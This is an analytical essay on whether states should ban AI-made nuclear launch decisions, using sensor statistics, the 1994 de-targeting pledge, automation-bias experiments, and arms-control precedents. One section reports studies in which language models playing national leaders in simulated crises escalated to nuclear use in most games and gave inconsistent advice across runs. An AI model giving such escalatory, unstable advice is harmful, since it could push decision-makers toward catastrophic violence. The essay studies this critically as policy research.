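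A more useful rule than a broad limit might therefore require at least two warning channels that share no model or training data, and let officers see each result separately. States could use as much AI as they liked within each channel. Other states would still find compliance nearly impossible to check, but a state would have its own reasons to follow the rule, since it gains nothing from believing a false alarm. However, requiring two sensors to agree would raise the share of missed attacks in the example from 1% to about 2%, and officers would have to wait for the second sensor, which takes longer if it is a radar.

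The starting figure of one in 10,000 matters as much as the sensors. If a crisis makes a real attack plausible enough that one suspicious event in 100 is genuine, an alarm from the original single sensor is right about 91% of the time instead of 9%. Sensors can't supply the starting figure, which comes from a judgement about what the other side is likely to do. Petrov made such a judgement when he asked himself who would start a war with five missiles.

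### Whether the fear applies to a launch ban

None of the uses that commanders have described would break a launch ban. Software that sorts sensor data, repels hackers, tracks glide vehicles or saves time runs before the president decides, and software that relays an order runs afterwards. Congress has put the principle of human control into law. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired American general, describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorizing or carrying out a launch. A ban might need a sentence saying it does not cover conventional interceptors, which may have to fire with little human involvement, but that would be easy to write.

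It is harder to understand why governments raise the same fear against texts that call only for human control and oversight. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so when they complained that Resolution 80/23 neglected AI's benefits. Cotton's testimony of March 2025 is good evidence that adopting AI is compatible with human control. In one paragraph he promised to bring AI into nuclear systems and repeated the human-in-the-loop policy of 2022. If Strategic Command saw no conflict between them, the resolution's call for control and oversight should not have threatened its plans.

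The governments may worry more that stricter texts would follow, perhaps with limits on warning software. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle "necessary" but "insufficient", and wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The worry is reasonable, but it is a reason to oppose the later texts. A government can accept the first text and refuse the next, as states often do.

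Drafters could also address the worry by stating that nothing in the text restricts AI in detection, tracking or cyber defence. Some advocates of limits would dislike this exemption because it would cover the part of nuclear command where a shared model could do the most damage without anyone noticing.

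## The 1994 de-targeting pledge and whether a launch ban would restrain anything

A launch ban that exempts detection, tracking and cyber defence would be easy for commanders to accept, but critics can object that this is because it would restrain nothing. The same objection was made to the January 1994 pledge by the United States and Russia to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other. Either country could have re-aimed its missiles within minutes, and neither could check what the other had done.

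### What the pledge changed

Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin signed the Moscow Declaration on 14 January 1994. The White House (1994) described it to reporters that day as "a very broad declaration" that included "a reference to detargeting". In that two-sentence reference (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994), the presidents announced that they would direct that the strategic missiles under their command be de-targeted by 30 May 1994. They also said that their countries would no longer operate nuclear forces, "day-to-day, in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". The words "day-to-day" leave each side free to operate its forces differently in a crisis. The passage does not mention inspections or require either side to remove a warhead or lower a missile's readiness.

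De-targeting changed only the data in the American missiles' guidance computers. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), three of the four US missile types (Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper) then held no targeting information. The computers in the older Minuteman III need a constant alignment reference, so the military set those missiles to points in the open ocean. Crews could restore real targets in "seconds to minutes". Britain de-targeted its missiles unilaterally, and China and Russia made each other a similar promise in 1994, along with a promise of no first use.

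The two governments did not let outside observers confirm the new settings, according to The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*. Observers would have learned little anyway, because a missile aimed at the ocean looks the same as one aimed at a city, and an inspector who read its guidance computer could be sure of the setting only until he left the silo. In September 1994, four months after the deadline, the presidents said in their *Joint Statement on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Security* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) that "important steps" had been taken to de-target the missiles, but not that both sides had finished. According to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting* (1998), in June 1997 the US House of Representatives took up presidential certifications about the de-targeting of Russian missiles, which suggests that some members wanted more than Russia's word.

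The 1994 pledge required little, as an incident in Paris in May 1997 shows. Yeltsin unexpectedly announced that Russia would remove the warheads from its missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly corrected him, saying that Russia would only stop aiming the missiles at those countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). Removing the warheads would have been a much bigger step, because crews need far longer to put them back than to load a target. Clinton's press secretary called the smaller step "a confidence-building measure", the Minnesota Daily reported.

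Defenders made two claims for the 1994 pledge. One was that it made accidental nuclear war less likely. Russia was in such turmoil that US officials feared its government might lose control of a weapon, and The Moscow Times argued that it would be better if such a weapon was not aimed at the United States. This argument is sound but narrow. An American Minuteman launched by accident on an ordinary day would fly towards the ocean, but the pledge does much less about a false alarm in a crisis, because crews would have time to restore the targets before they fired. FAS describes the settings of American missiles only, so it is hard to judge how much the pledge protected Americans, who had more to fear from Russian missiles.

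The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* made the other claim, in reply to observers who had called the agreement "purely symbolic, totally unverifiable". It argued that the pledge had far-reaching implications for strategic planning, even in other nuclear powers. This is harder to believe, because if crews could restore the targets within minutes, the war plans containing them must have survived.

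### Why a launch ban might be empty

The objection to a launch ban is that it would change nothing on the day it took effect, because no state is known to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." Russia's Perimeter system may be an exception if it is more automatic than its designers said.

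Critics can add that nobody could rely on a launch ban once it was agreed, because a government could secretly change its launch software and would reveal too much by letting others inspect it. The ban also would not stop AI from influencing nuclear decisions through warning and advice. Jordan Schneider, the host of the ChinaTalk podcast, argued that once a stressed president has five minutes to choose a war plan, the situation is already terrible whoever decides, so AI might do the most good by keeping things from going wrong earlier.

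The first step is correct as far as outsiders know, but the ban could still be useful, since a rule can also cover conduct that has not begun. De-targeting best illustrates the point about altered software, but crews could restore targets in minutes because engineers had designed the missiles for it. A state that has never connected its sensors to its launch system would have to build and test the connection first, while one that had built the connection and switched it off could break the ban as quickly as the Americans could re-aim a Minuteman. A launch ban should therefore forbid building and testing such a connection as well as using it.

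The last step, that AI has its influence earlier, is partly documented in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that US commanders in the war against Iran used the Maven Smart System, which combines and analyses targeting data, to get information in minutes that used to take hours or days. It takes experiments to find out whether such software changes what people decide.

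### How people treat advice about aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2023 preprint by Horowitz and Kahn that was published in 2024, describes the largest experiment. In 2022, they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomly chose whether the advice was right.

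People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after advice from an AI. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right and the participants were barely better than chance. In five unhurried practice rounds, each with two possible answers, they got an average of 2.65 right, when guessing would have given 2.5. It was therefore sensible for them to listen to an adviser. The experiment is a better measure of how willing people are to defer to a machine than of how often they are wrong to do so.

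In a newer study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. Their summary tables show that cadets changed 14% of their answers after advice and the public 23%, while another part of their analysis gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Either way, the cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public. The cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was a machine made little difference.

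In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, the public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to such errors and suggest that their training helped, although they say they cannot prove it. Part of the difference may simply be that the cadets had less reason to change their minds, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public only 52%.

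Accidents have happened both when crews relied on automated systems and when they overrode them. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries killed three people in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to failures in the automated identification system and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the output of their combat system. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. A rule that made officers more suspicious of machines would have helped in the Patriot cases but done harm aboard the *Vincennes*.

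These experiments also differ from a nuclear alarm in when people receive advice, which matters more than the participants' age or rank. Everyone in the survey identified the aircraft before receiving advice, so they had a judgement of their own to defend. A president has no independent view of a missile track and may hear the machine's assessment first. Experience may not help either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A warning model that had worked for years would be consistently accurate. On the other hand, a president has advisers, while a cadet in a survey had seven seconds and a bonus worth 0.1% of a course mark. The experiments cannot show which difference would matter more.

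### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have studied the advice rather than the people who receive it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

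Press accounts of Payne's study all cite a figure of 95%, but for different things. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to signalling, which includes threats and alerts. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported that at least one side used a tactical weapon, one meant for military targets in the area of fighting, in 20 of the 21 games. Payne writes that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and later that tactical weapons were used in 95% of games.

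He also says that tactical use was less common than signalling, which is compatible with at least one side using tactical weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Each game had two sides, and his percentages for each model imply that 32 of the 42 sides, or about three-quarters, used them. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum.

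The 95% figure reflects the game's rules as well as the models. A side that escalated further than its opponent gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities counted in full only after somebody had used a tactical weapon. In one scenario, the prompt included the claim that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. Under such rules, a tactical strike can be a good move and conceding ground is usually a bad one, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions.

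GPT-5.2's choices changed sharply with the setting, which is the most useful result for anyone considering such a model as an adviser. It used tactical weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight appearances in games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects, and he warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Even so, testing the model only in the games without deadlines would have given a misleading picture of it.

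*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested models with single questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models each answered every version five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. The highest rate of nuclear use was 1.9%.

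These rates look far lower than Payne's, but part of the gap comes from how each study counts. His average game had about 16 turns, and so about 31 choices. If a model had a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, independently of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be about 45%. The rest of the gap may come from his rules, an opponent who escalates, and the use of different versions of most of the models.

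Jensen and colleagues also found that all five runs of a model agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. A leader who saw one answer would not know that the same model might give a different one on another run. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This may reflect sensible reasoning about a weak state or merely what people have written about that country, and the study was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

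Neither simulation included a human decision-maker or a comparison with human players. Their results can't be meaningfully combined with those of the aircraft experiments, for instance by multiplying the 23% of answers in which a model chose a nuclear option by the 9% of trials in which people followed wrong advice. A nuclear threat is not always wrong advice, and a person who accepts a suggestion about an aircraft may not accept one about a nuclear strike. None of these studies tested how real commanders respond to a model's advice during a nuclear crisis.

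The last step of the objection is therefore plausible but unmeasured. Advice does sway some people, and models can give unstable and aggressive advice, but the evidence does not show how often a real leader would act on it. If AI's influence does lie mostly in warning and advice, a launch ban would be insufficient, though it would still forbid something dangerous.

### Forbidding it while it is cheap

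The simplest reply to the objection is that governments should ban automated launch now because none of them would have to give anything up. Once a state had an automated launch system, it would also have officers who relied on it, contractors who maintained it and rivals who wanted their own. The Moscow Times reported that Russian military leaders were "not at all concerned" about de-targeting. The two presidents set a deadline less than five months away, and they could hardly have moved that fast on a measure their generals opposed.

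Governments may come to want automated launch, which weakens critics' objection that a ban is unnecessary because nobody wants it. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister has described having less than a minute to assess an incoming missile. Payne also cites an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because the systems reduce human control. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might find that attractive.

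A launch ban would work best against a state that automates its launch system to make its threats more credible. The state has to tell its enemies about the automation to gain that credibility, and under a ban it would be announcing a breach. This need for disclosure does not help against a government that automates its launch secretly to make sure of revenge, or one that hints at automation without admitting it.

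### Two treaties that came before the weapons

States have banned nuclear deployments before anyone carried them out. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all nine nuclear-armed states have joined, bans stationing nuclear weapons in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans placing nuclear weapons or their launch installations on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. Neither treaty restricted the weapons that the superpowers relied on. Missiles could still fly through space to their targets, and submarines could still carry missiles.

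A critic in 1967 could have called the Outer Space Treaty empty for the same reasons that apply to a launch ban. Nobody had nuclear weapons in orbit, ground-based missiles did the job better, and the treaty provided no way to inspect satellites before launch. The Soviet Union soon came close to violating the treaty with a missile that would enter a low orbit and come down before completing a full circle, but the United States decided that this was not a violation. Under a launch ban, states would likewise design systems that barely comply, such as one that fires unless an officer stops it within 20 seconds.

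In 2024 the US government said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which Russia denied. Because of the treaty, Washington could object on legal grounds before anything was in orbit, and Russia had to veto a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the rule. The treaty did not prevent the suspected project, but it made Russia deny it instead of defending it.

The two treaties are good precedents for getting governments to agree on a launch ban. They show that rivals will accept a legal duty, with little or no inspection, about a weapon that they don't have and that has little military value at the time. They are weaker precedents for getting governments to comply. To break either treaty, a state must build a weapon and move it into place by rocket or ship, which takes time and may alert foreign intelligence. A state can change its launch software without building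 or moving anything. People can also generally tell whether a weapon is in space or on the seabed, but they may disagree about whether a machine has "decided".

De-targeting is the closer technical analogy, since it too concerned computer data that outsiders could not read. But it helped mainly on ordinary days, whereas an automated launch system is most dangerous in a crisis, when a frightened leader might switch it on. A promise that a leader can undo in minutes is least useful then. To be more useful than de-targeting, a launch ban would have to change something that takes longer to undo.

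### What a legal duty does inside a state

Supporters of a ban can point out that it would also affect the people who design and run the systems. Engineers would have to plan for it and could make the final step a physical act that electronics can't bypass. A government that later wanted automatic launch would have to rebuild equipment, which might take months, and more people would have to know about the change. This is the best answer to the objection that software can be altered unseen, although foreign governments would still have to take the design on trust.

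Officers would also train for the rule. The West Point results are consistent with the idea that training helps people use a machine's advice well, and the Patriot accidents show what can happen when a service gets used to the automatic setting. The evidence that training helps is modest, and any defence ministry can order better courses without a treaty. De-targeting did not need a treaty either. The presidents ordered it, and the military carried out the order, at least in the United States.

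A treaty adds more when a leader wants to abandon human control over launch. An officer or engineer ordered to connect a model to the launch system could refuse because the order was illegal, and a legislator could ask why the government had requested money for the work. In the United States, Congress has already put the principle of human control into law, so a treaty would mainly make that principle harder to abandon. A treaty would offer much less protection in a country where nobody can safely refuse the leader.

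A legal duty also covers only what its wording specifies. An officer who passes on a false alarm from a faulty model, and a president who believes it, would both comply with a launch ban. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad political principle into "operational safeguards", so that human launch authority remains meaningful. A ban could include a few of these, such as the physical final step or a rule that a person must approve each launch after an attack is detected. If it also specified how officers must check a model's warning before it reaches the president, it would become a broad limit and face the objections that governments raise to such limits.

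## Unilateral pledges against treaties: the 1991 nuclear withdrawals and the biological weapons ban

Governments could put a launch ban into a treaty or simply announce that they will follow one. Two precedents suggest that a treaty is not always the safer choice. In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow promised in speeches to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and they largely did. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a binding treaty, but then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

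### Eight days in the autumn of 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells, mines and depth bombs. On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical weapons and remove the others from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He had warned the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, by telephone beforehand, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). Gorbachev called back on 5 October and said he would destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, move naval weapons into storage, and take 503 long-range missiles off alert. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin repeated these promises for Russia and made others, including an offer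 to halve the stock of tactical bombs and missiles for aircraft. These speeches are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

Both governments had selfish reasons for the cuts. Corin reports in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that a US Joint Staff study had found nuclear artillery shells expensive, trouble-prone and largely obsolete. Accounts differ on whether the Joint Chiefs wanted deeper or shallower cuts than Bush did, but the Chiefs were willing to give up some of their own weapons. A failed coup against Gorbachev in August then convinced Bush that Moscow might lose control of its warheads. He asked his advisers for proposals in early September and announced them three weeks later.

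Soviet officials had the same fear. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, a 2018 policy brief by Sokov and Potter, reports that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition movement, had tried to seize nuclear weapons. Gorbachev also had little trouble accepting the substance, since Bush had taken up ideas that Gorbachev had proposed years earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016).

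The pledges led to large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons. Corin cites estimates that the US stock fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, while the Soviet and then Russian stock fell from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. He puts the total withdrawn at perhaps 17,000, and Sokov and Potter put it at 25,000 or more. Most of the gap probably comes from uncertainty about the Soviet stock. The two countries together cut about 16,900 weapons by 2001 if Corin's lowest figure for the 1991 Soviet stock is right, and about 23,600 if his highest is.

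Sceptics say the two countries would have made these cuts anyway. The United States had already retired several types of tactical weapon before Bush spoke, and Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the Russian weapons would have become obsolete and been scrapped regardless. That may be true of the totals, but the pledges probably had more effect on the timing, and Bush was worried about the next few months. Russia had brought its tactical weapons home from the other former Soviet republics by the spring of 1992, though the Soviet military had started withdrawing them before Bush's speech.

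### Disputes over what the presidents had promised

The presidents exchanged speeches but never signed a common text, so they had no agreed definitions. Both sides promised to move naval weapons into "central storage". The Americans took this to mean depots far from the ships and submarines, while the Russians meant any depot run by the defence ministry department that guards warheads, including some at naval bases. In 2007 the head of that department, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said that Russia could redeploy the weapons "if necessary". The United States had kept the same freedom, since Bush's promise about ships applied only in "normal circumstances", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

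The presidents had also mostly promised to cut percentages or whole categories, without saying how many weapons they had. Since 2004 Russia has said that it cut its tactical weapons by 75%. The Arms Control Association puts the Soviet stock in 1991 at 12,000 to nearly 21,700, so a 75% cut might have left anywhere from 3,000 to about 5,400 weapons. Verkhovtsev said the pledges had required a cut of only 64%. The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that almost 75% of the warheads would be destroyed or put into storage under Gorbachev's promises alone. According to Corin, the United States promised to destroy its entire stock of 850 Lance missile warheads, yet by 1997 it had dismantled 1,170 of them.

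Both countries missed their deadlines. The United States finished destroying its weapons in 2003, five years late. In 2004 Russia told an NPT meeting that its work was "almost complete". Six months later its foreign ministry called the initiatives a "goodwill" gesture rather than an obligation. The following year, the US State Department complained that Russia had not said publicly what had happened to its nuclear mines, artillery shells and some other types of weapon. But Sokov and Potter think that Russia kept destroying weapons and probably finished two or three years after denying that it was obliged to. In 2018 the foreign ministry declared, for no apparent reason, that the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today". A State Department report of about 2022 found Russia in compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*.

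Sokov and Potter concluded in 2018 that changes in the political climate had not affected the reductions. Later events have weakened that conclusion. In June 2023 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had moved tactical warheads to Belarus, which had sent its Soviet ones to Russia in 1992. Later that year Congress ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, from which Bush had removed such weapons. Neither step broke any law, because the initiatives were not legally binding. Still, neither Russia nor the United States has rebuilt its nuclear artillery, and the pledges have lasted longer than several arms control treaties of the same period.

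### Why presidents choose speeches

In the same autumn as Bush's announcement, the political scientist Charles Lipson published *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991). He gave four reasons governments may prefer informal agreements: to avoid a formal and conspicuous promise, to avoid ratification by a legislature, to stay free to change the deal, or to act quickly. Bush's announcement was conspicuous, because he made it on prime-time television, but the other three reasons fit it well. Lipson argued that a treaty is mainly a way for a state to stake more of its reputation on keeping its word. He did not think treaties are much easier to enforce than informal promises, because no world government enforces either.

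The difficulty of ratifying treaties explains much of the American interest in informal deals. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. When Barack Obama wanted to cut strategic warheads by another third in 2013, he suggested a joint declaration because he expected the Senate to resist. Moscow refused to discuss lower limits unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

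A treaty does not have to be slow, though. In November 2001 George W. Bush proposed large cuts in strategic warheads without a formal agreement, citing the 1991 initiatives as a model. Putin wanted a treaty. They compromised on the Moscow Treaty, signed six months later, which Corin considers "very short on substance". A short treaty that restates an informal deal can be almost as quick to conclude as the deal itself, although legislative approval may then delay it.

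In his reply to Bush, Gorbachev also proposed negotiating a binding, verifiable agreement on tactical weapons, but Washington was not ready for negotiations and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1997 to take up the subject, but nothing came of it. Sokov and Potter wrote in 2018 that Russia still preferred binding agreements and mistrusted informal ones. But Russia has turned down both kinds of agreement on AI in nuclear command, so sponsors can't expect to win its support just by changing the legal form.

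### A treaty with no inspectors

Biological disarmament also began with a unilateral pledge. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. His advisers saw little use for them in a country with nuclear weapons, and they did not want poorer states to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Soviet Union at first insisted that a treaty cover chemical weapons too, but it dropped that demand in 1971 and signed the convention in 1972.

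In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The drafters had to refer to purpose because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and scientists need dangerous germs to study diseases. The convention does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

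The Soviet leadership expanded its biological weapons programme almost as soon as it had signed the ban. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes that worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Together with the military laboratories, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

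American officials had suspected as much and questioned Moscow in 1980, but they never took the case to the Security Council. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed on visits to each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included Russia's military laboratories. The US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

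Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating as well. He changed his mind only after visiting US sites in December 1991. Until then, the United States had no good way to prove its compliance to the people whose fear of American weapons helped to justify the Soviet programme. Launch software could raise the same problem, because an American promise not to automate retaliation would hardly reassure Russian engineers who believed that Washington had secretly done so.

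Governments negotiated a protocol to add inspections to the biological weapons ban. The talks ran from 1995 until 2001, when the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets. The same trade-off between detection and secrecy makes inspections of nuclear command hard to accept.

### What legal form added

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal offer a way to compare the cases. They rate an agreement on how strongly it obliges states, how precise it is, and how far it delegates interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court. They call an agreement "hard" law if it rates high on all three and "soft" law if it is weaker on at least one. Hard law makes promises more credible and helps settle gaps in the text, but it takes longer to negotiate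 and restricts governments more, so they do not treat soft law as a failed attempt at hard law. They expect states to want hard law most when cheating is tempting and difficult to detect.

The biological convention is strong on obligation, moderate on precision and very weak on delegation. The 1991 initiatives are weak on obligation and delegation and uneven on precision, since "all nuclear artillery shells" is clear and "central storage" is not. The treaty was therefore harder law, but it lacked the delegation that might have exposed the Soviet programme.

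The biological weapons convention did have some effect. Soviet officials had to hide their programme and lie about Sverdlovsk. The convention gave Britain and the United States legal grounds to demand an explanation, though no right to inspect Soviet sites. When Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme, he was meeting an obligation his country already had. The convention also set a standard that most states without such weapons have followed, though many of them had no plans to build any. But it may have made the secret programme more valuable by disarming the other side. That effect was probably small, because Nixon had decided to disarm before the treaty existed.

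### Why one promise held better than the other

Self-interest explains more of the difference than legal form does. In 1991 both armies were giving up weapons they no longer much wanted. In 1972 only the Americans were, and the treaty gave Soviet leaders no reason to want germ weapons any less. No government now says it wants automated launch, so a launch ban looks closer to the 1991 case. But if a government came to see automated launch as protection against a decapitation strike, as the Soviet designers of Perimeter considered doing, it would want the banned system just as Soviet leaders wanted germ weapons in 1972.

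It also helped that part of the 1991 withdrawal was visible. Between 1985 and 2001 the United States closed 142 of its 164 nuclear storage sites, many of them in allied countries that would have noticed if the weapons had stayed. A biological laboratory, however, looks the same from outside whatever it makes. A launch computer also looks the same whatever software it runs, and it takes up much less space.

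The cuts in artillery shells and mines were hard to undo because replacing thousands of dismantled warheads takes years and a lot of money. The arguments were about the weapons in storage, since they could be returned to the fleet. Biological weapons are easier to restore because a laboratory can grow a new stock from a frozen sample.

A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is a continuing duty, whereas the 1991 pledges could be completed. Bush and Gorbachev promised specific one-time actions, and once they had taken them, the promises needed little further attention. A state that promises human control has to keep refusing to automate launch decisions. The Biological Weapons Convention imposed both kinds of duty. States had to destroy their stocks within nine months and never make more, and the Soviet Union violated the second duty on a vast scale.

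Governments could make their pledges on AI more like the 1991 ones by announcing a physical change. The *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, recommends an "air gap" between the launch command and the systems for warning and advice, with no electronic connection between them. A president could order the military to remove any such connection by a certain date and invite other leaders to do the same. Outsiders would have to trust that the work had been done, but officers would have a specific task to complete, and a successor would have to order the connection rebuilt to reverse it.

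Domestic politics favoured both the 1991 withdrawals and the biological weapons convention. Small teams in Washington and Moscow prepared the 1991 announcements, and Bush's advisers kept even the State Department out until the last moment. The convention needed the Senate's approval, which it received unanimously in 1974, after the American weapons were gone. A treaty containing only a launch ban might have a chance in the Senate, since Congress has put the principle of human control into law. A treaty that also limited warning software would give senators who want better missile defences a good reason to vote against it.

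### Treaty first, or declarations first

The most prominent call for a treaty came from outside government. In July 2026 the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration, urged states to adopt "an international treaty prohibiting the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to maintain "meaningful human control". *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people attended the conference that produced the declaration, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear weapons researchers and AI experts from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

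The participants were right to want an obligation, but "reckless" is a poor word for a treaty because every government would describe its own use of AI as careful. Like the biological convention's test of peaceful purpose, the word describes how responsibly an owner behaves, which is harder to observe than the system itself. In the preceding sentence, which is much better, the participants say that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Negotiators could turn that into a launch ban, whereas the treaty the participants request would be a broad limit that governments could interpret loosely.

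Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network replied to the declaration on 27 July. He thinks the treaty deserves serious consideration but will take time. In his view, confidence-building measures by governments "can proceed in parallel" and establish the practices for a later agreement. His model is the Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada exchange military information and announce large exercises. He also wants the five nuclear-weapon states to agree on a common agenda that covers human control and the treatment of AI-generated assessments in warning systems.

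The historical evidence for his argument is mixed. Governments adopted the first Vienna Document in November 1990, within days of signing a treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe, and Nixon's 1969 pledge helped make the biological convention possible. But no treaty has followed the 1991 initiatives in 35 years. The difference seems to be whether anyone was already negotiating. In 1969 a committee in Geneva had a British draft to discuss, and in 1990 the talks on conventional forces were nearly over. In 1991 Gorbachev offered talks and Washington declined. Nobody is now negotiating a treaty on AI in nuclear command, so a declaration might reduce the pressure for one. Governments could guard against this by setting a date in the declaration for talks to start.

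Researchers at Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, are more doubtful about treaties. They consider superpower-era arms control "unlikely to work" with three nuclear peers and unresolved disputes in several regions. They also think polarized politics in democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could prevent a treaty or wreck it later. But they see more room for agreement on the combination of AI and nuclear weapons than on either alone, and they have started a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might both accept.

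Their point about three peers is strong for limits on warheads, since China, Russia and the United States would have to agree on a ratio and each might fear the other two together. It is much weaker for a launch ban, which involves no ratio. They also reply usefully to the worry that technology will outrun any agreement. They argue that what matters is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which is slow enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years.

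*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that agreements to limit AI in this field are unlikely because verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, and that states should instead reduce the risks of their own systems. The advice is sensible, but the prediction is too broad, because the Biological Weapons Convention shows that states will sign an arms control treaty that nobody can verify. The Soviet programme that violated the convention is a good reason for them to be more reluctant next time.

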